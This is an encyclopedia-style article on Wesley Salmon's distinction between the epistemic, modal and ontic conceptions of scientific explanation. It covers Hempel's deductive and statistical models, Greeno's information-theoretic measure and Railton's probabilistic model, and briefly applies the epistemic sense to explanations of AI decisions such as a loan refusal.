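# The epistemic conception of explanation: Wesley Salmon's distinction and its use in judging explanations of AI outputs

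## Salmon's three conceptions of explanation

The epistemic conception of explanation is the view that something is an explanation because of its bearing on knowledge, expectation or understanding. In 1982 the American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1925–2001) presented it as one of three general views about what it is to explain an event. He took the label "epistemic" from the philosopher Alberto Coffa, who had used it in 1977 to describe what had long been the standard theory of explanation. Salmon argued against the epistemic conception and defended the ontic conception, which ties explanation to the causes and regularities in the world that lie behind an event, whether or not anyone could have expected it. Researchers who build and test explanations of AI outputs have since used "epistemic" for a related idea, that an explanation should increase its recipient's knowledge or understanding.

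Salmon's first illustration was a lunar eclipse. Suppose one occurs tonight and someone asks why. One answer is that it was to be expected, because anyone who knew the laws of motion and last week's positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon could have predicted it. A second is that, given those positions and laws, it had to happen. A third is that the Earth produced the eclipse by moving between the Sun and the Moon and blocking the light, as the regular motions of the three bodies make it do from time to time.

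These answers correspond to the epistemic, modal and ontic conceptions, which Salmon set out in a 1982 essay later reprinted in his *Causality and Explanation* (1998). On the epistemic conception, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is that the event occurs. On the modal conception, it shows that the laws of nature made the event necessary in the circumstances, and it need not be an argument. On the ontic conception, it shows the event's place in a pattern that exists in nature. Salmon conceded that for an eclipse the difference looks like one of emphasis. It becomes serious only for chance events, which the theory he was reacting to had particular trouble explaining.

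### Hempel's two models

That theory was Carl Hempel's, and his 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim set the terms of the modern debate. Its words "explanandum", for what is to be explained, and "explanans", for what explains it, are now standard. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel developed two main models of how an explanans explains a particular event.

His example of the deductive-nomological (D-N) model comes from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing dishes, Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and pushed the soap film outward. When the glass cooled, the air contracted. The explanans consists of statements of particular conditions, $C_1, \dots, C_k$ (the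 glasses had been in hot suds, soapy water had formed a film around the rims), and general laws, $L_1, \dots, L_r$ (the gas laws, laws about heat exchange and the elasticity of soap film). The explanandum sentence $E$ follows deductively from them.

Salmon's *The First Decade (1948-57)* lists Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions for an explanation: the deduction must be valid, and the explanans must contain at least one general law that the deduction needs, have empirical content, and be true. Without the condition about laws, too much would count as an explanation. For example, "the bubbles expanded and then receded" entails that the bubbles expanded, but nobody would accept it as the reason why they did.

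The inductive-statistical (I-S) model covers cases where no exceptionless law is available. For example, John Jones has a severe streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin does not always work, so the explanans can only include a statistical law, which states that the probability of recovery ($R$) given infection ($S$) and penicillin ($P$), written $p(R, S \cdot P)$, is close to 1. Together with the facts that Jones had the infection and took the drug, this law strongly supports the conclusion that he recovered, but does not guarantee it. Hempel insisted that "practically certain" describes the relation between these premises and the conclusion, not the recovery itself, which might be unlikely relative to other evidence.

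In both models the explanans shows that one should have expected the event, and for Hempel this is the sense in which an explanation lets people understand why it occurred. Hempel used the word "epistemic" differently from Salmon. He applied it to why-questions that ask for grounds for believing something, such as why anyone should think a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, and he distinguished these from requests for explanation. But he also held that any adequate explanation must be able to serve as grounds for believing that the event occurs, and this claim makes his theory epistemic in Salmon's sense.

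### Where the distinction came from

By the mid-1970s this theory was losing influence. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a chapter of his 1989 history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon credits two papers with making him see that philosophers had different ideas of what an explanation is.

*Probable Explanation* (Mellor, 1976) is one of them. Mellor began by arguing that people want explanations for things they know to be so but which, for all else they know, might have been otherwise. Mathematics calls for few explanations because a proof shows both that a theorem is true and that it could not have been false. In history and physics, people often know that something happened without knowing that it had to happen. Nazi Germany and Soviet Russia did not look like inevitable allies, so people ask why they signed the Ribbentrop–Molotov pact. People can likewise ask why one radium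 atom decayed when others just like it did not.

A causal explanation closes the gap, since whatever follows from truths must itself be true. If no sufficient cause exists or can be found, a probabilistic explanation can still narrow the gap. Mellor held that, other things equal, such an explanation is better the higher the probability it gives the event. Salmon described this as a theory of "degrees of necessitation", a phrase that does not appear in Mellor's paper. Mellor's view of high probability was thus close to Hempel's, but he held it for different reasons. He denied that explanations are inferences, since people who ask why an event happened already know that it did and don't need premises from which to infer it.

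The other paper, Alberto Coffa's *Probabilities* (1977), compared Hempel's I-S model with a rival that Salmon had put forward in 1971, the statistical-relevance model. On that model, one explains an event by assembling all the factors that make a difference to its probability, however high or low that probability is. According to Salmon, Coffa saw that the two models use different kinds of probability. In Hempel's model, probability measures how strongly some statements support another, so Coffa called the conception behind it epistemic. In the statistical-relevance model, probabilities are facts about the world, and Coffa called the conception behind it ontic. Salmon took these probabilities to be long-run frequencies, while Coffa took them to be propensities (built-in tendencies to produce one outcome or another).

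Salmon then extended Coffa's pair of terms beyond statistics. In "Why Ask, 'Why?'?", his 1978 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division, he applied them to the general contrast between explaining by inference and explaining by causes. He was surprised to find both conceptions in Hempel's long 1965 essay, which opens by describing an explanation as an argument that the phenomenon was to be expected and ends by saying that science explains phenomena by showing that they "fit into a nomic nexus", or web of laws. Salmon suspected that Hempel had not noticed the difference.

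Salmon took the modal conception from Mellor and added it to the other two after giving a seminar in Melbourne in late 1978. The 1982 essay was the first to present all three. Chapter 4 of *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (Salmon, 1984) divided the epistemic conception into inferential, information-theoretic and question-answering versions. In the same book, Salmon called the prevailing version of the epistemic conception untenable and the modal conception scientifically outdated, and defended a causal theory of the ontic kind. In *Scientific Explanation* (Salmon, 1985), a paper for a symposium that Hempel chaired, he claimed that one can find all three conceptions in Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*.

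### Why chance events divide them

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, every event can in principle be deduced from earlier conditions, had to happen given those conditions, and has a fixed place in the pattern of causes. An account that meets one of the three standards will therefore usually meet the others.

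The match is not perfect even here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* notes, one can deduce an eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon after it as well as from their positions before it, and Salmon did not accept the backward deduction as an explanation. A determinist might be able to fix this by requiring that the conditions precede the event being explained.

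No such repair works for radioactive decay. In Salmon's example, an alpha particle inside a uranium nucleus repeatedly strikes the barrier at the edge. It nearly always bounces back, but on rare occasions it tunnels through and escapes. Quantum mechanics gives escape a probability of the order of $10^{-38}$, and on the usual interpretation of the theory, no hidden factor determines which outcome occurs. The modal conception therefore implies that an escape has no explanation, because it did not have to happen. Hempel's form of the epistemic conception implies that physics can explain the bounces, which were highly probable, but not the escape. On the ontic conception, the same wave function explains both, because both belong to one statistical pattern and the size of the probability does not matter.

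Salmon set the modal conception aside because of cases like this. Its defenders must either assume that determinism is true before doing any physics, or say that quantum mechanics fails to explain the events it is most successful with. He found neither tenable. The argument looks decisive against a modal conception that requires strict necessity, at least for anyone who allows that the world might be indeterministic.

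Mellor's version is harder to dismiss because he designed it to allow for chance. Salmon read it as a theory of partial entailment, on which the explanans entails the event to some degree. He objected that measuring such degrees requires assigning prior probabilities to every statement in a language, which can be done in infinitely many ways, with no good reason to prefer one. This objection seems not to apply to Mellor's statistical examples, where he took the probabilities to be physical propensities, which nobody has to choose in advance. Salmon made a better objection earlier, in a note to his 1982 essay. Replacing necessity with high inductive probability turns the modal conception into the epistemic one, while replacing it with high physical probability produces a form of the ontic one. Mellor's paper has elements of both, since he measures the gap by "epistemic possibility" and also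 says that all chances are explanatory probabilities. Either way, little remains that is distinctively about necessity.

Mellor's own argument against the other side remains a difficulty for it. He proposed that nothing explains an event if it would have explained the event's not happening just as well. The statistical-relevance model fails this test, and so does the wave function that covers both the bounce and the escape. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin all come up tails. According to Mellor, the coin's fairness explains the very likely fact that the tosses were not all heads, but not why they were all tails. In the abstract of his paper, Coffa counts this result among the "paradoxical consequences" of Salmon's model and concludes that a realist theory of statistical explanation must accept them. Salmon replied that the principle behind the test must be rejected, and that people find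 it hard to give up because they still picture the world as deterministic. Rejecting it is a real drawback, but it allows Salmon to say that physics explains improbable events as fully as probable ones.

### Three senses of "epistemic"

Since the 1980s, writers have used "epistemic conception" for at least three different claims, and an argument for or against one often does not apply to the others.

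Coffa and Salmon were thinking chiefly of Hempel's claim that explanations are arguments, which Salmon called the third dogma of empiricism. One of his objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that an irrelevant premise does no harm to an argument but ruins an explanation. Hempel's account doesn't depend on any particular person's state of mind. When he says that the bubbles were to be expected, he means that the premises support the conclusion, whether or not Dewey was surprised at the sink.

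In the philosophy of mechanisms, a movement that emerged around 2000, "epistemic" came to refer to the claim that explanations are representations. *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation* (Oleksowicz 2023) describes the change. Carl Craver holds that the mechanism in the world can itself be the explanation. Opponents such as William Bechtel, who call their position epistemic, reply that explaining is something people do with descriptions, diagrams and models. Henk de Regt goes further and finds Salmon's labels misleading, because even a causal explanation of the sort Salmon favoured is an item of knowledge. By this usage, Salmon's written account of the eclipse is epistemic, although it is not an argument and does not address what anyone should expect. Showing that explanations are representations therefore does not vindicate Hempel's view that they are arguments showing an event was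 to be expected.

The remaining claim is that an explanation succeeds or fails by its effect on a person's epistemic state: what the person believes, how strongly, and what they can infer from it. This is the sense that matters for AI. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and a program lists the three inputs that weighed most in the decision. By this standard, the list succeeds if the applicant can now tell, say, what the model would have done with a higher income, or if a loan officer can now spot a mistake. A step-by-step derivation of the refusal from the model's millions of parameters would come close to Hempel's ideal, and a full diagram of the computation would be a representation, yet either could leave the applicant as puzzled as before. The engineer who built the model might learn nothing new from a single sentence that helps the applicant a great deal. Salmon's case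 against Hempel relied on improbable events and irrelevant premises, and someone can accept all of it and still ask whether a reader has learned anything from an explanation.

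## Explanation as grounds for expecting an event

Hempel's theory remains the most detailed account of how an explanans can give people grounds for expecting an event. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948) set out its original four conditions, which applied to deductive explanations. Hempel's later work on statistical explanation required some changes, which Salmon describes in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. The argument can now be inductive or deductive, and the law it needs can be statistical or universal. The requirements of empirical content and truth stay the same. A fifth condition, the requirement of maximal specificity, concerns relevant knowledge and makes a difference only to statistical explanations.

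Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that the condition about empirical content is redundant, since any argument that has the right form and needs a law also meets it. An argument that meets the conditions on form, laws and content is a potential explanation. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. This was a potential explanation, but it fails the truth condition because phlogiston does not exist.

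Hempel came to doubt his original argument for the truth condition. The 1948 argument was that if strong evidence were enough, an explanation could be correct at one time and incorrect later, when new evidence came in. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, called this argument "of questionable merit" and distinguished whether an explanation is true from how well the evidence supports it, which is all that people can judge in practice.

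### A deduction line by line

One of Hempel's stock examples asks why the flame of a Bunsen burner turned yellow at a particular moment. The answer is that someone had put a piece of rock salt in it. The full derivation is:

1. Whenever a sodium compound is in a Bunsen flame, the flame turns yellow. (law)
2. All rock salt is a sodium compound. (law)
3. At time $t$, this piece of rock salt was in this Bunsen flame. (particular condition)
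4. This piece of rock salt is a sodium compound. (from 2 and 3)
5. At time $t$, this flame turned yellow. (from 1, 3 and 4)

Lines 1 to 3 are the explanans and line 5 is the explanandum. Anyone who knew the first three lines in advance could have worked out the fifth. Without line 1, nothing connects the salt with the colour, so the deduction fails.

The account therefore depends on distinguishing laws from generalizations that just happen to be true. Hempel noted that laws support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure implies that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it that way. But if every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald, it does not follow that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. Nor does the generalization explain why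 Harry Smith, who is a member, is bald.

This helps with examples but does not define a law, because philosophers find claims about what would have happened just as hard to analyse. Hempel's theory depends on a distinction between laws and accidental generalizations that it does not provide. Salmon illustrated the difficulty with two generalizations that he supposed to be true: no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kg, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. They have the same form, but the first is an accident, while the second is a law because a few kilograms of enriched uranium are enough to start a chain reaction.

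### Probability in place of deduction

The inductive-statistical model can be shown with an urn that holds 999 white balls and one black one. Someone draws a ball and it is white. Let $D$ stand for being a draw from this urn, $W$ for producing a white ball, and $d$ for this particular draw. Hempel's explanation is then

$$\frac{p(W, D) = 0.999, \quad Dd}{Wd}\ \ [0.999]$$

The first premise is a statistical law about how often draws produce white balls. The number in brackets measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is a different quantity from the frequency in the law, although the two are equal here. Hempel required the number in brackets to be close to 1, but thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

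On this model, nothing explains why a single toss of a fair coin came up heads. But the coin's fairness does explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because the probability of that is above 0.95.

When a coin is tossed ten times, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails do not occur. The model can explain why each of these does not occur, because each has a probability of 1,023/1,024 of not occurring. But together these 1,023 facts amount to the fact that the coin produces the one sequence it does. The model cannot explain that fact, because its probability is 1/1,024. Hempel accepted this as an inevitable feature of inductive explanation. It is awkward for a theory of understanding, because a person could understand why each of the 1,023 sequences did not occur and still not understand why none of them did.

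### Why the explanation depends on what people know

True premises can also strongly support opposite conclusions. Hempel imagined a warm, sunny 27 November in Stanford, where the probability of such weather on a November day is, say, 0.95, which seems to explain the sunshine. But suppose the day before was cold and rainy, and the probability of warm, sunny weather after such a day is only 0.2. If the 27th had not been warm and sunny, someone could have explained that with the second figure, which gives it a probability of 0.8. One could then explain the weather whichever way it turned out. Deductive explanations don't have this problem, because true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

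Assessing the explanation against all the available evidence would not solve the problem. People who ask why something happened usually know that it did, so the evidence already includes the explanandum and gives it a probability of 1. Hempel needed a rule that uses other relevant knowledge without letting the known outcome fix the probability.

His solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. Let $K$ be the set of statements that scientists accept at a given time. Suppose someone explains why a case $b$ has a feature $G$ by placing it in a class $F$ and citing the law $p(G, F) = r$. If $K$ and the premises together imply that $b$ also belongs to a narrower class $F_1$ within $F$, then they must also imply that $p(G, F_1) = r$. The rule does not apply when the value of $p(G, F_1)$ follows from the mathematics of probability alone. Without this exception, every such explanation would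 fail, because $b$ belongs to the class of $F$s that are $G$, and in that class the probability of $G$ is trivially 1.

Someone who knows about the rain on the 26th can no longer explain the sunshine with the 0.95 figure. Read literally, the requirement also rules out the 0.2 figure, because that figure covers days after cold, rainy ones at any time of year. The person has no acceptable explanation without the probability for November days that follow cold, rainy days.

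Hempel concluded that statistical explanation of particular events is "essentially relative to a given knowledge situation". The 0.95 figure may explain the sunshine only until someone looks up the previous day's weather, even though looking it up changes neither the weather nor the statistics. A deductive argument with true premises is a true explanation whether or not anyone knows the premises are true, but Hempel held that inductive-statistical explanations have no comparable notion of truth independent of what people know.

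This makes his theory more strongly epistemic than the claim that explanations are arguments. Whether a statistical argument explains an event depends partly on what scientists accept, though not on the beliefs of the particular person asking. Two arguments with true premises can still support opposite conclusions, and the requirement only ensures that scientists cannot accept both as explanations at the same time.

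### Explanation and prediction

In both of Hempel's models, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, given the laws and the particular conditions. Salmon calls this "nomic expectability." If this is what makes something an explanation, then explanations and predictions should have the same structure, as Hempel and Oppenheim concluded in 1948. In their view, the only difference is that people who explain an event already know about it and look for premises, while people who predict one have the premises and work out what will happen.

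By 1965 Hempel had split the thesis into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if people had known its premises early enough. He defended this claim, arguing that an answer to "Why did it happen?" must give good reason to believe that it did happen. The second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, which he considered open to question.

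People can predict an event without being able to explain it. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, so they could predict the best angle before Galileo derived the rule from his laws of projectile motion. The same laws gave him a new prediction, that shots angled equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges. In a simpler example of prediction without explanation, Salmon has tried many tasteless figs from a tree and warns a friend that the next one will be tasteless too. Even a law may not be enough for an explanation, since we can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer's fall doesn't explain the storm.

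In 1957 the philosopher Israel Scheffler made what Salmon considered the only major criticism of the theory in its first decade. Scheffler pointed out that a prediction is a statement, made at a particular time, that something will happen later. A person can make one without giving reasons, so a prediction is not normally an argument. Hempel agreed, but said that the thesis was about the arguments scientists use to support their predictions. This answers the objection but makes the thesis narrower than it sounds. A correct forecast does not show that the forecaster could explain the event, since it may have been a guess.

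Scheffler also observed that people sometimes explain future events, as when an astronomer explains why the sun will rise tomorrow. This helps Hempel because it suggests that timing does not distinguish explanation from prediction.

Events that people seem able to explain but could not have predicted are a harder test for the half that Hempel defended. The philosopher Michael Scriven's example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose earlier infection went untreated. Untreated syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis. But only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they will not.

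Hempel replied that a necessary condition doesn't usually explain an event. Nobody can win the Irish sweepstakes without a ticket, but buying one doesn't explain why a particular man won. Salmon still found the paresis case telling. Hempel seems right that syphilis doesn't explain why this patient developed paresis when most others with the same infection did not. But the infection may still explain something, since it makes paresis far more likely than in the general population.

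Prediction then largely disappeared from discussions of explanation for about forty years. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas argues that this weakened theories of explanation. She suggests treating explanations as cognitive tools that help people generate new predictions, though she does not want to revive the symmetry thesis. Galileo's derivation is a good example of such a tool.

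Peter Railton, a philosopher whose 1980 dissertation Salmon admired, noticed that the two parts of nomic expectability can conflict. When a single atom decays, for example, the event falls under a law, but nobody should have expected it. Hempel kept expectability in such cases, whereas Railton kept the laws. The same conflict underlies a mismatch that Salmon found in Hempel's 1965 essay, which opens with an epistemic definition of explanation and closes with an ontic one. Salmon preferred the closing definition, though for causal explanation he would have changed the "nomic" nexus to a "causal" one.

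### Explanation as reduced uncertainty

The psychologist James Greeno kept the link between explanation and knowledge but gave up the demand for high probability. His measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that represents uncertainty. If a variable $M$ has possible values $m$, its entropy is

$$H(M) = -\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)$$

in units called bits. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. Let $S$ be the variable that is meant to explain $M$. $H(M|S)$ is the average uncertainty about $M$ that remains once one knows the value of $S$, and the information transmitted is the difference:

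$$I(S;M) = H(M) - H(M|S)$$

Suppose half of a population has been exposed to an infection. Of those exposed, 80% fall ill, compared with 20% of the rest, so half of the population falls ill overall and the entropy $H(M)$ is 1 bit. Within each group, one outcome has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves an entropy of about 0.722 bits. The theory that links exposure with illness therefore transmits about 0.278 bits.

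If 80% of people fell ill whether or not they were exposed, exposure would transmit no information, even though illness was likely. A cause can also transmit information even if its effect remains improbable. If half of a group had latent untreated syphilis, a quarter of those people developed paresis and nobody else did, the infection would transmit about 0.138 bits. In an online book review, the statistician Cosma Shalizi relates the measure to Salmon's statistical-relevance model, which groups together all the conditions that give an outcome the same probability. This grouping loses none of the transmitted information.

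Salmon thought Greeno's approach was the most promising for anyone who still wanted an epistemic conception after the criticisms of Hempel. One reason was that he agreed with Greeno that what matters is whether the explanatory facts make a difference to the outcome. He also saw a similarity to theories that treat explanation as unification, because Greeno rated whole theories rather than explanations of single events. Joseph Hanna, another early advocate of the information-theoretic approach, drew on his work testing statistical models of learning to develop a different measure.

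Salmon thought the approach failed in some respects. Greeno's *Theoretical Entities in Statistical Explanation* (1970) tried to show that appealing to theories can increase the information transmitted, but Salmon argued that the method would not work.

The same paper defines transmitted information in terms of the entropies of the two sets of variables, separately and together. It can be written as $H(S) + H(M) - H(S \times M)$, which stays the same if $S$ and $M$ are swapped. In the example, 80% of the people who fall ill had been exposed, so learning who is ill also removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty about who had been exposed. But falling ill does not explain the earlier exposure to infection. Anyone using the measure must decide in advance which variables explain the others, because the measure cannot be used to determine this. Hempel's account has a similar problem with a flagpole and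 its shadow, since one can deduce the length of either from that of the other.

*On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* (online 2022) objects that explanatory power should not depend on how often the initial conditions occur. If only 1% of the population were exposed, and the illness rates among exposed and unexposed people did not change, the information transmitted would fall from 0.278 bits to about 0.012, even though the infection would be just as dangerous to anyone exposed to it. This seems a serious fault in a measure of how well exposure explains illness. It is less serious if the aim is to measure how much the theory reduces uncertainty across a population, since rare exposure can account for little of the variation in who falls ill.

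Greeno's aim was closer to the second. In *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970), he argued that rating a theory's overall explanatory power is less problematic than rating explanations of single events by how probable they make those events, and more relevant to assessing the state of knowledge. Splitting the 0.278 bits into individual cases shows the problem with single events. Knowing that a person was exposed raises the probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of about 0.68 bits if the person falls ill. It lowers the probability of staying well from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of about 1.32 bits if the person stays well. Greeno's measure averages these gains and losses over the population, so we can use it to rate the theory without deciding whether anything explains why one exposed person stayed well.

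## Salmon's case for the ontic conception

Greeno's measure does not settle whether anything explains a single improbable event. Salmon thought that physics explains such events routinely, and this was half of his case against the epistemic conception. The other half was that people can have excellent grounds for expecting an event and still have no explanation of it. His argument, which is aimed mainly at Hempel, comes to this:

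1. If explaining an event consists in giving law-based grounds for expecting it, then all such grounds explain, and nothing explains an improbable event.
2. Some law-based grounds do not explain. A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, and the length of a flagpole's shadow is a reason to believe that the pole has a certain height, but neither explains what it supports.
3. Physics explains the decay of a uranium nucleus, although the decay was extremely improbable.
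4. So explaining an event does not consist in giving law-based grounds for expecting it.

Either the barometer case or the uranium case would be enough for the conclusion, but they require different changes to Hempel's theory. Someone troubled only by the barometer can keep the theory and add that the explanans must cite causes, while anyone who accepts the uranium case has to give up the idea that an explanation must show that its explanandum was to be expected.

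### Grounds for expectation that do not explain

One way to repair the barometer argument is to add the cause: whenever the barometer falls, the atmospheric pressure is falling, and whenever the pressure falls, the weather turns bad. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, took this version from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey but thought it was still a poor explanation because it leaves out how falling pressure makes the weather worse. Salmon, prompted by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, thought it also includes too much, because the barometer is only evidence that the pressure is falling and so doesn't belong in an explanation of the storm.

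A defender of Hempel could reply that the generalization about barometers is not a law. If someone pumps the air out of a box containing a barometer, the reading falls but the weather stays the same.

This reply does not work for the flagpole. If the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a pole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$, because light travels in straight lines. At 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a 10-metre shadow, and either length can be deduced from the other. Yet only the deduction from pole to shadow seems to explain anything, although Bas van Fraassen later disputed this with a story about a tower. Salmon argued that the pole produces the shadow by blocking the light, while the shadow does not cause the pole's height.

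### An explanation of an improbable event

Uranium-238 has a mean life of 6.5 billion years, so a given nucleus has a chance of about 1.5 in 10 billion of decaying in a given year. Suppose that one nucleus, $u$, decays this year by emitting an alpha particle. Railton argued that physics explains this, as Hempel's theory cannot allow, and he described the form of the explanation in his deductive-nomological-probabilistic (D-N-P) model. It has three parts:

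1. **A derivation of a probabilistic law from theory.** The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus has a height of 24.2 million. In classical physics the particle could never get out. But when physicists solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for this particle and barrier, they find a small probability that it will tunnel through. This gives the decay constant $\lambda$, the probability of decay per unit of time.
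2. **A deduction about the particular nucleus.** Every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length $t$, unless radiation from outside disturbs it. The nucleus $u$ was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no radiation disturbed it. Therefore $u$ had this probability of emitting an alpha particle.
3. **A "parenthetic addendum".** The nucleus $u$ did emit an alpha particle.

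The addendum does not follow from the rest, so the explanation as a whole is not an argument. Using the decay as a premise would make the explanation circular. Without the addendum, the explanation would explain why $u$ had a certain chance of decaying, but not the decay itself.

Railton agreed that none of this shows the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it, but he saw no defect in that, since neither was true. The model explains "why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did".

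Salmon treats improbable outcomes like probable ones mainly because the same process produces both. If a genuinely random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black stop, Hempel's theory allows the odds to explain why the wheel stopped on red, but never why it stopped on black.

The D-N-P model also does without Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose physicists discovered that uranium-238 nuclei come in two kinds with different chances of decay. On Hempel's approach, the old explanation would have been acceptable relative to what physicists knew at the time. For Railton, it would have been false all along, regardless of what they knew, because it relied on a false law.

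This objectivity depends on single nuclei having real physical probabilities, or propensities. Railton admitted that propensities are "notoriously unclear" and that his model fails if nobody can make sense of them. The model also applies only to genuinely indeterministic processes. If hidden differences between patients determine who recovers after taking penicillin, the recovery rate does not explain any patient's recovery, even if it is useful to doctors.

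### The deductivist reply

Deductivists hold that all scientific explanations are deductive arguments. They can accept the first two parts of Railton's model and reject the addendum. Salmon discusses the version of deductivism that John Watkins, a follower of Karl Popper, defended in 1984. According to Watkins, physics explains why a nucleus had a precise chance of decaying, but if its decay was a matter of chance, nothing explains why it decayed.

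Watkins allowed explanations of particular events that involve enormous numbers of atoms. For example, 10 milligrams of radon contains more than $10^{19}$ atoms. After two half-lives, or 7.64 days, the probability that between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams remain differs from 1 by less than $10^{-10^{15}}$. Watkins treated a statistical law this close to certainty as physically equivalent to a law without exceptions, so he could deduce the result from it. Railton had already criticized Jeffrey for making a similar exception. People can ignore such tiny chances when they make decisions, but events that unlikely can still happen.

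Salmon replied that deductivism leaves out much of applied science. Courts want to know why a particular oil tank collapsed or a particular heavy smoker developed lung cancer, and the answers may involve chance.

Salmon also argued that deductivism separates explanations from causes, using two imaginary machines from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The first never gives a candy bar unless someone inserts a shilling, but occasionally, by chance, it takes the coin and gives nothing. The second always gives a bar for a shilling, but occasionally gives one when nobody has paid. Suppose someone puts a shilling in each and gets a bar from both. Mackie held that the coin caused the first machine to give a bar, because it would not have given one otherwise. He denied this for the second machine, since it might have given a bar anyway. For a deductivist, the coin explains only the second machine's bar,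 because one can deduce that the second machine will give a bar, but not that the first will.

Because candy machines of this kind are artificial, Salmon added an example with two photon detectors. The first never clicks without a photon but misses a few photons. The second detects every photon but sometimes clicks without one. On the deductivist's view, a photon causes the first detector to click but doesn't explain the click, whereas it explains the second detector's click but doesn't cause it.

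This argument is stronger for the failing machine than for the free-bar machine. It is hard to deny that the coin helps explain why the failing machine gave a bar. But in judging the free-bar machine, Mackie assumes that a cause must be a necessary condition. If the coin set off the mechanism that released the bar, many people would say that it caused the bar to come out, even if a bar might have come out by chance without the coin.

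Woodward offers deductivists a better defence in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*. He points out that quantum mechanics would not be a serious theory if it only listed half-lives and similar facts. It explains these facts by deriving them all from the Schrödinger equation, so it explains probabilities. Physicists can also compare theories without mentioning explanations of single outcomes. For example, modern quantum mechanics gives a better explanation of why electrons in atoms have only certain energies than Niels Bohr's 1913 theory, which simply imposed the restriction because it gave the right results. Woodward challenged Salmon to find a realistic comparison that does require explanations of single outcomes.

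Salmon's legal cases meet only part of this challenge. Smoking distinguishes a smoker from other people, but nothing distinguishes a nucleus that decays from an identical one that does not. Any facts that explain the decay would also have explained its not happening, which Mellor's principle forbids. One objection to giving up the principle is that it would allow empty explanations, such as attributing both a patient's recovery and a patient's death to God's will. Salmon answered that the trouble with God's will is that nobody has an independent way to find out what it is, while physicists have a great deal of evidence for the probabilities in quantum mechanics.

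This removes one reason for rejecting the uranium premise but does not establish the premise, which remains the most disputable step in the argument. Deductivists who reject it still have to say what is wrong with the explanations in the barometer and shadow examples.

### From statistical relevance to causes

To establish the ontic conception, Salmon had to do more than refute Hempel. He also had to say what an explanation provides, if not grounds for expectation, and his first answer was relevance. *Statistical Explanation* (Salmon 1971) gives examples of arguments that fit Hempel's models but explain nothing, because the factor they cite makes no difference to the outcome. John Jones recovers from a cold within a week of taking vitamin C, as almost everyone who takes it does, but people recover just as often without it. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills does not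 become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without them either.

On the statistical-relevance (S-R) model, a factor $C$ is relevant to an outcome $E$ within a class $A$ if and only if

$$P(E \mid A \text{ and } C) \neq P(E \mid A)$$

To explain why a member of $A$ had the outcome $E$, one divides $A$ into groups using only relevant factors, until no further factor would change the probability of $E$ within any group. The explanation consists of these groups, the probability of $E$ in each, and the group the case belongs to. If exposure is the only relevant factor in the infection example, the explanation of an exposed person's illness consists of the illness rates among exposed people (80%) and unexposed people (20%), and the fact that this person was exposed. The same information explains why another exposed person stayed well.

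Vitamin C fails the test, but a falling barometer passes it, since storms are more common after the glass falls. Salmon dealt with this through a relation called screening off. Let $S$ be a storm, $B$ a falling barometer and $D$ a drop in atmospheric pressure. Then

$$P(S \mid D \text{ and } B) = P(S \mid D)$$

Given a drop in pressure, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the chance of a storm. The pressure still makes a difference given a falling barometer, because the barometer might be faulty. The drop in pressure therefore screens off the barometer reading, and Salmon's rule was to leave any screened-off factor out of an explanation.

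For some years Salmon hoped to define causation in such statistical terms. Some common causes fit this idea. In one of his examples, two siblings catch mumps at the same birthday party. Once we take their exposure into account, the illness of one makes the illness of the other no more likely. But when a photon collides with an electron, their energies afterwards must add up to roughly the energy of the incoming photon. The two energies remain correlated even when we take the collision into account, so the common cause does not screen off one effect from the other.

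In 1978, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Salmon wrote that a collection of relevant factors does not provide a complete explanation, "or much of anything in the way of an explanation". By 1980 he had given up trying to explain events by statistical relations alone. He now treated those relations as evidence for causes, and held that the causes explained the event.

### Causal processes and interactions

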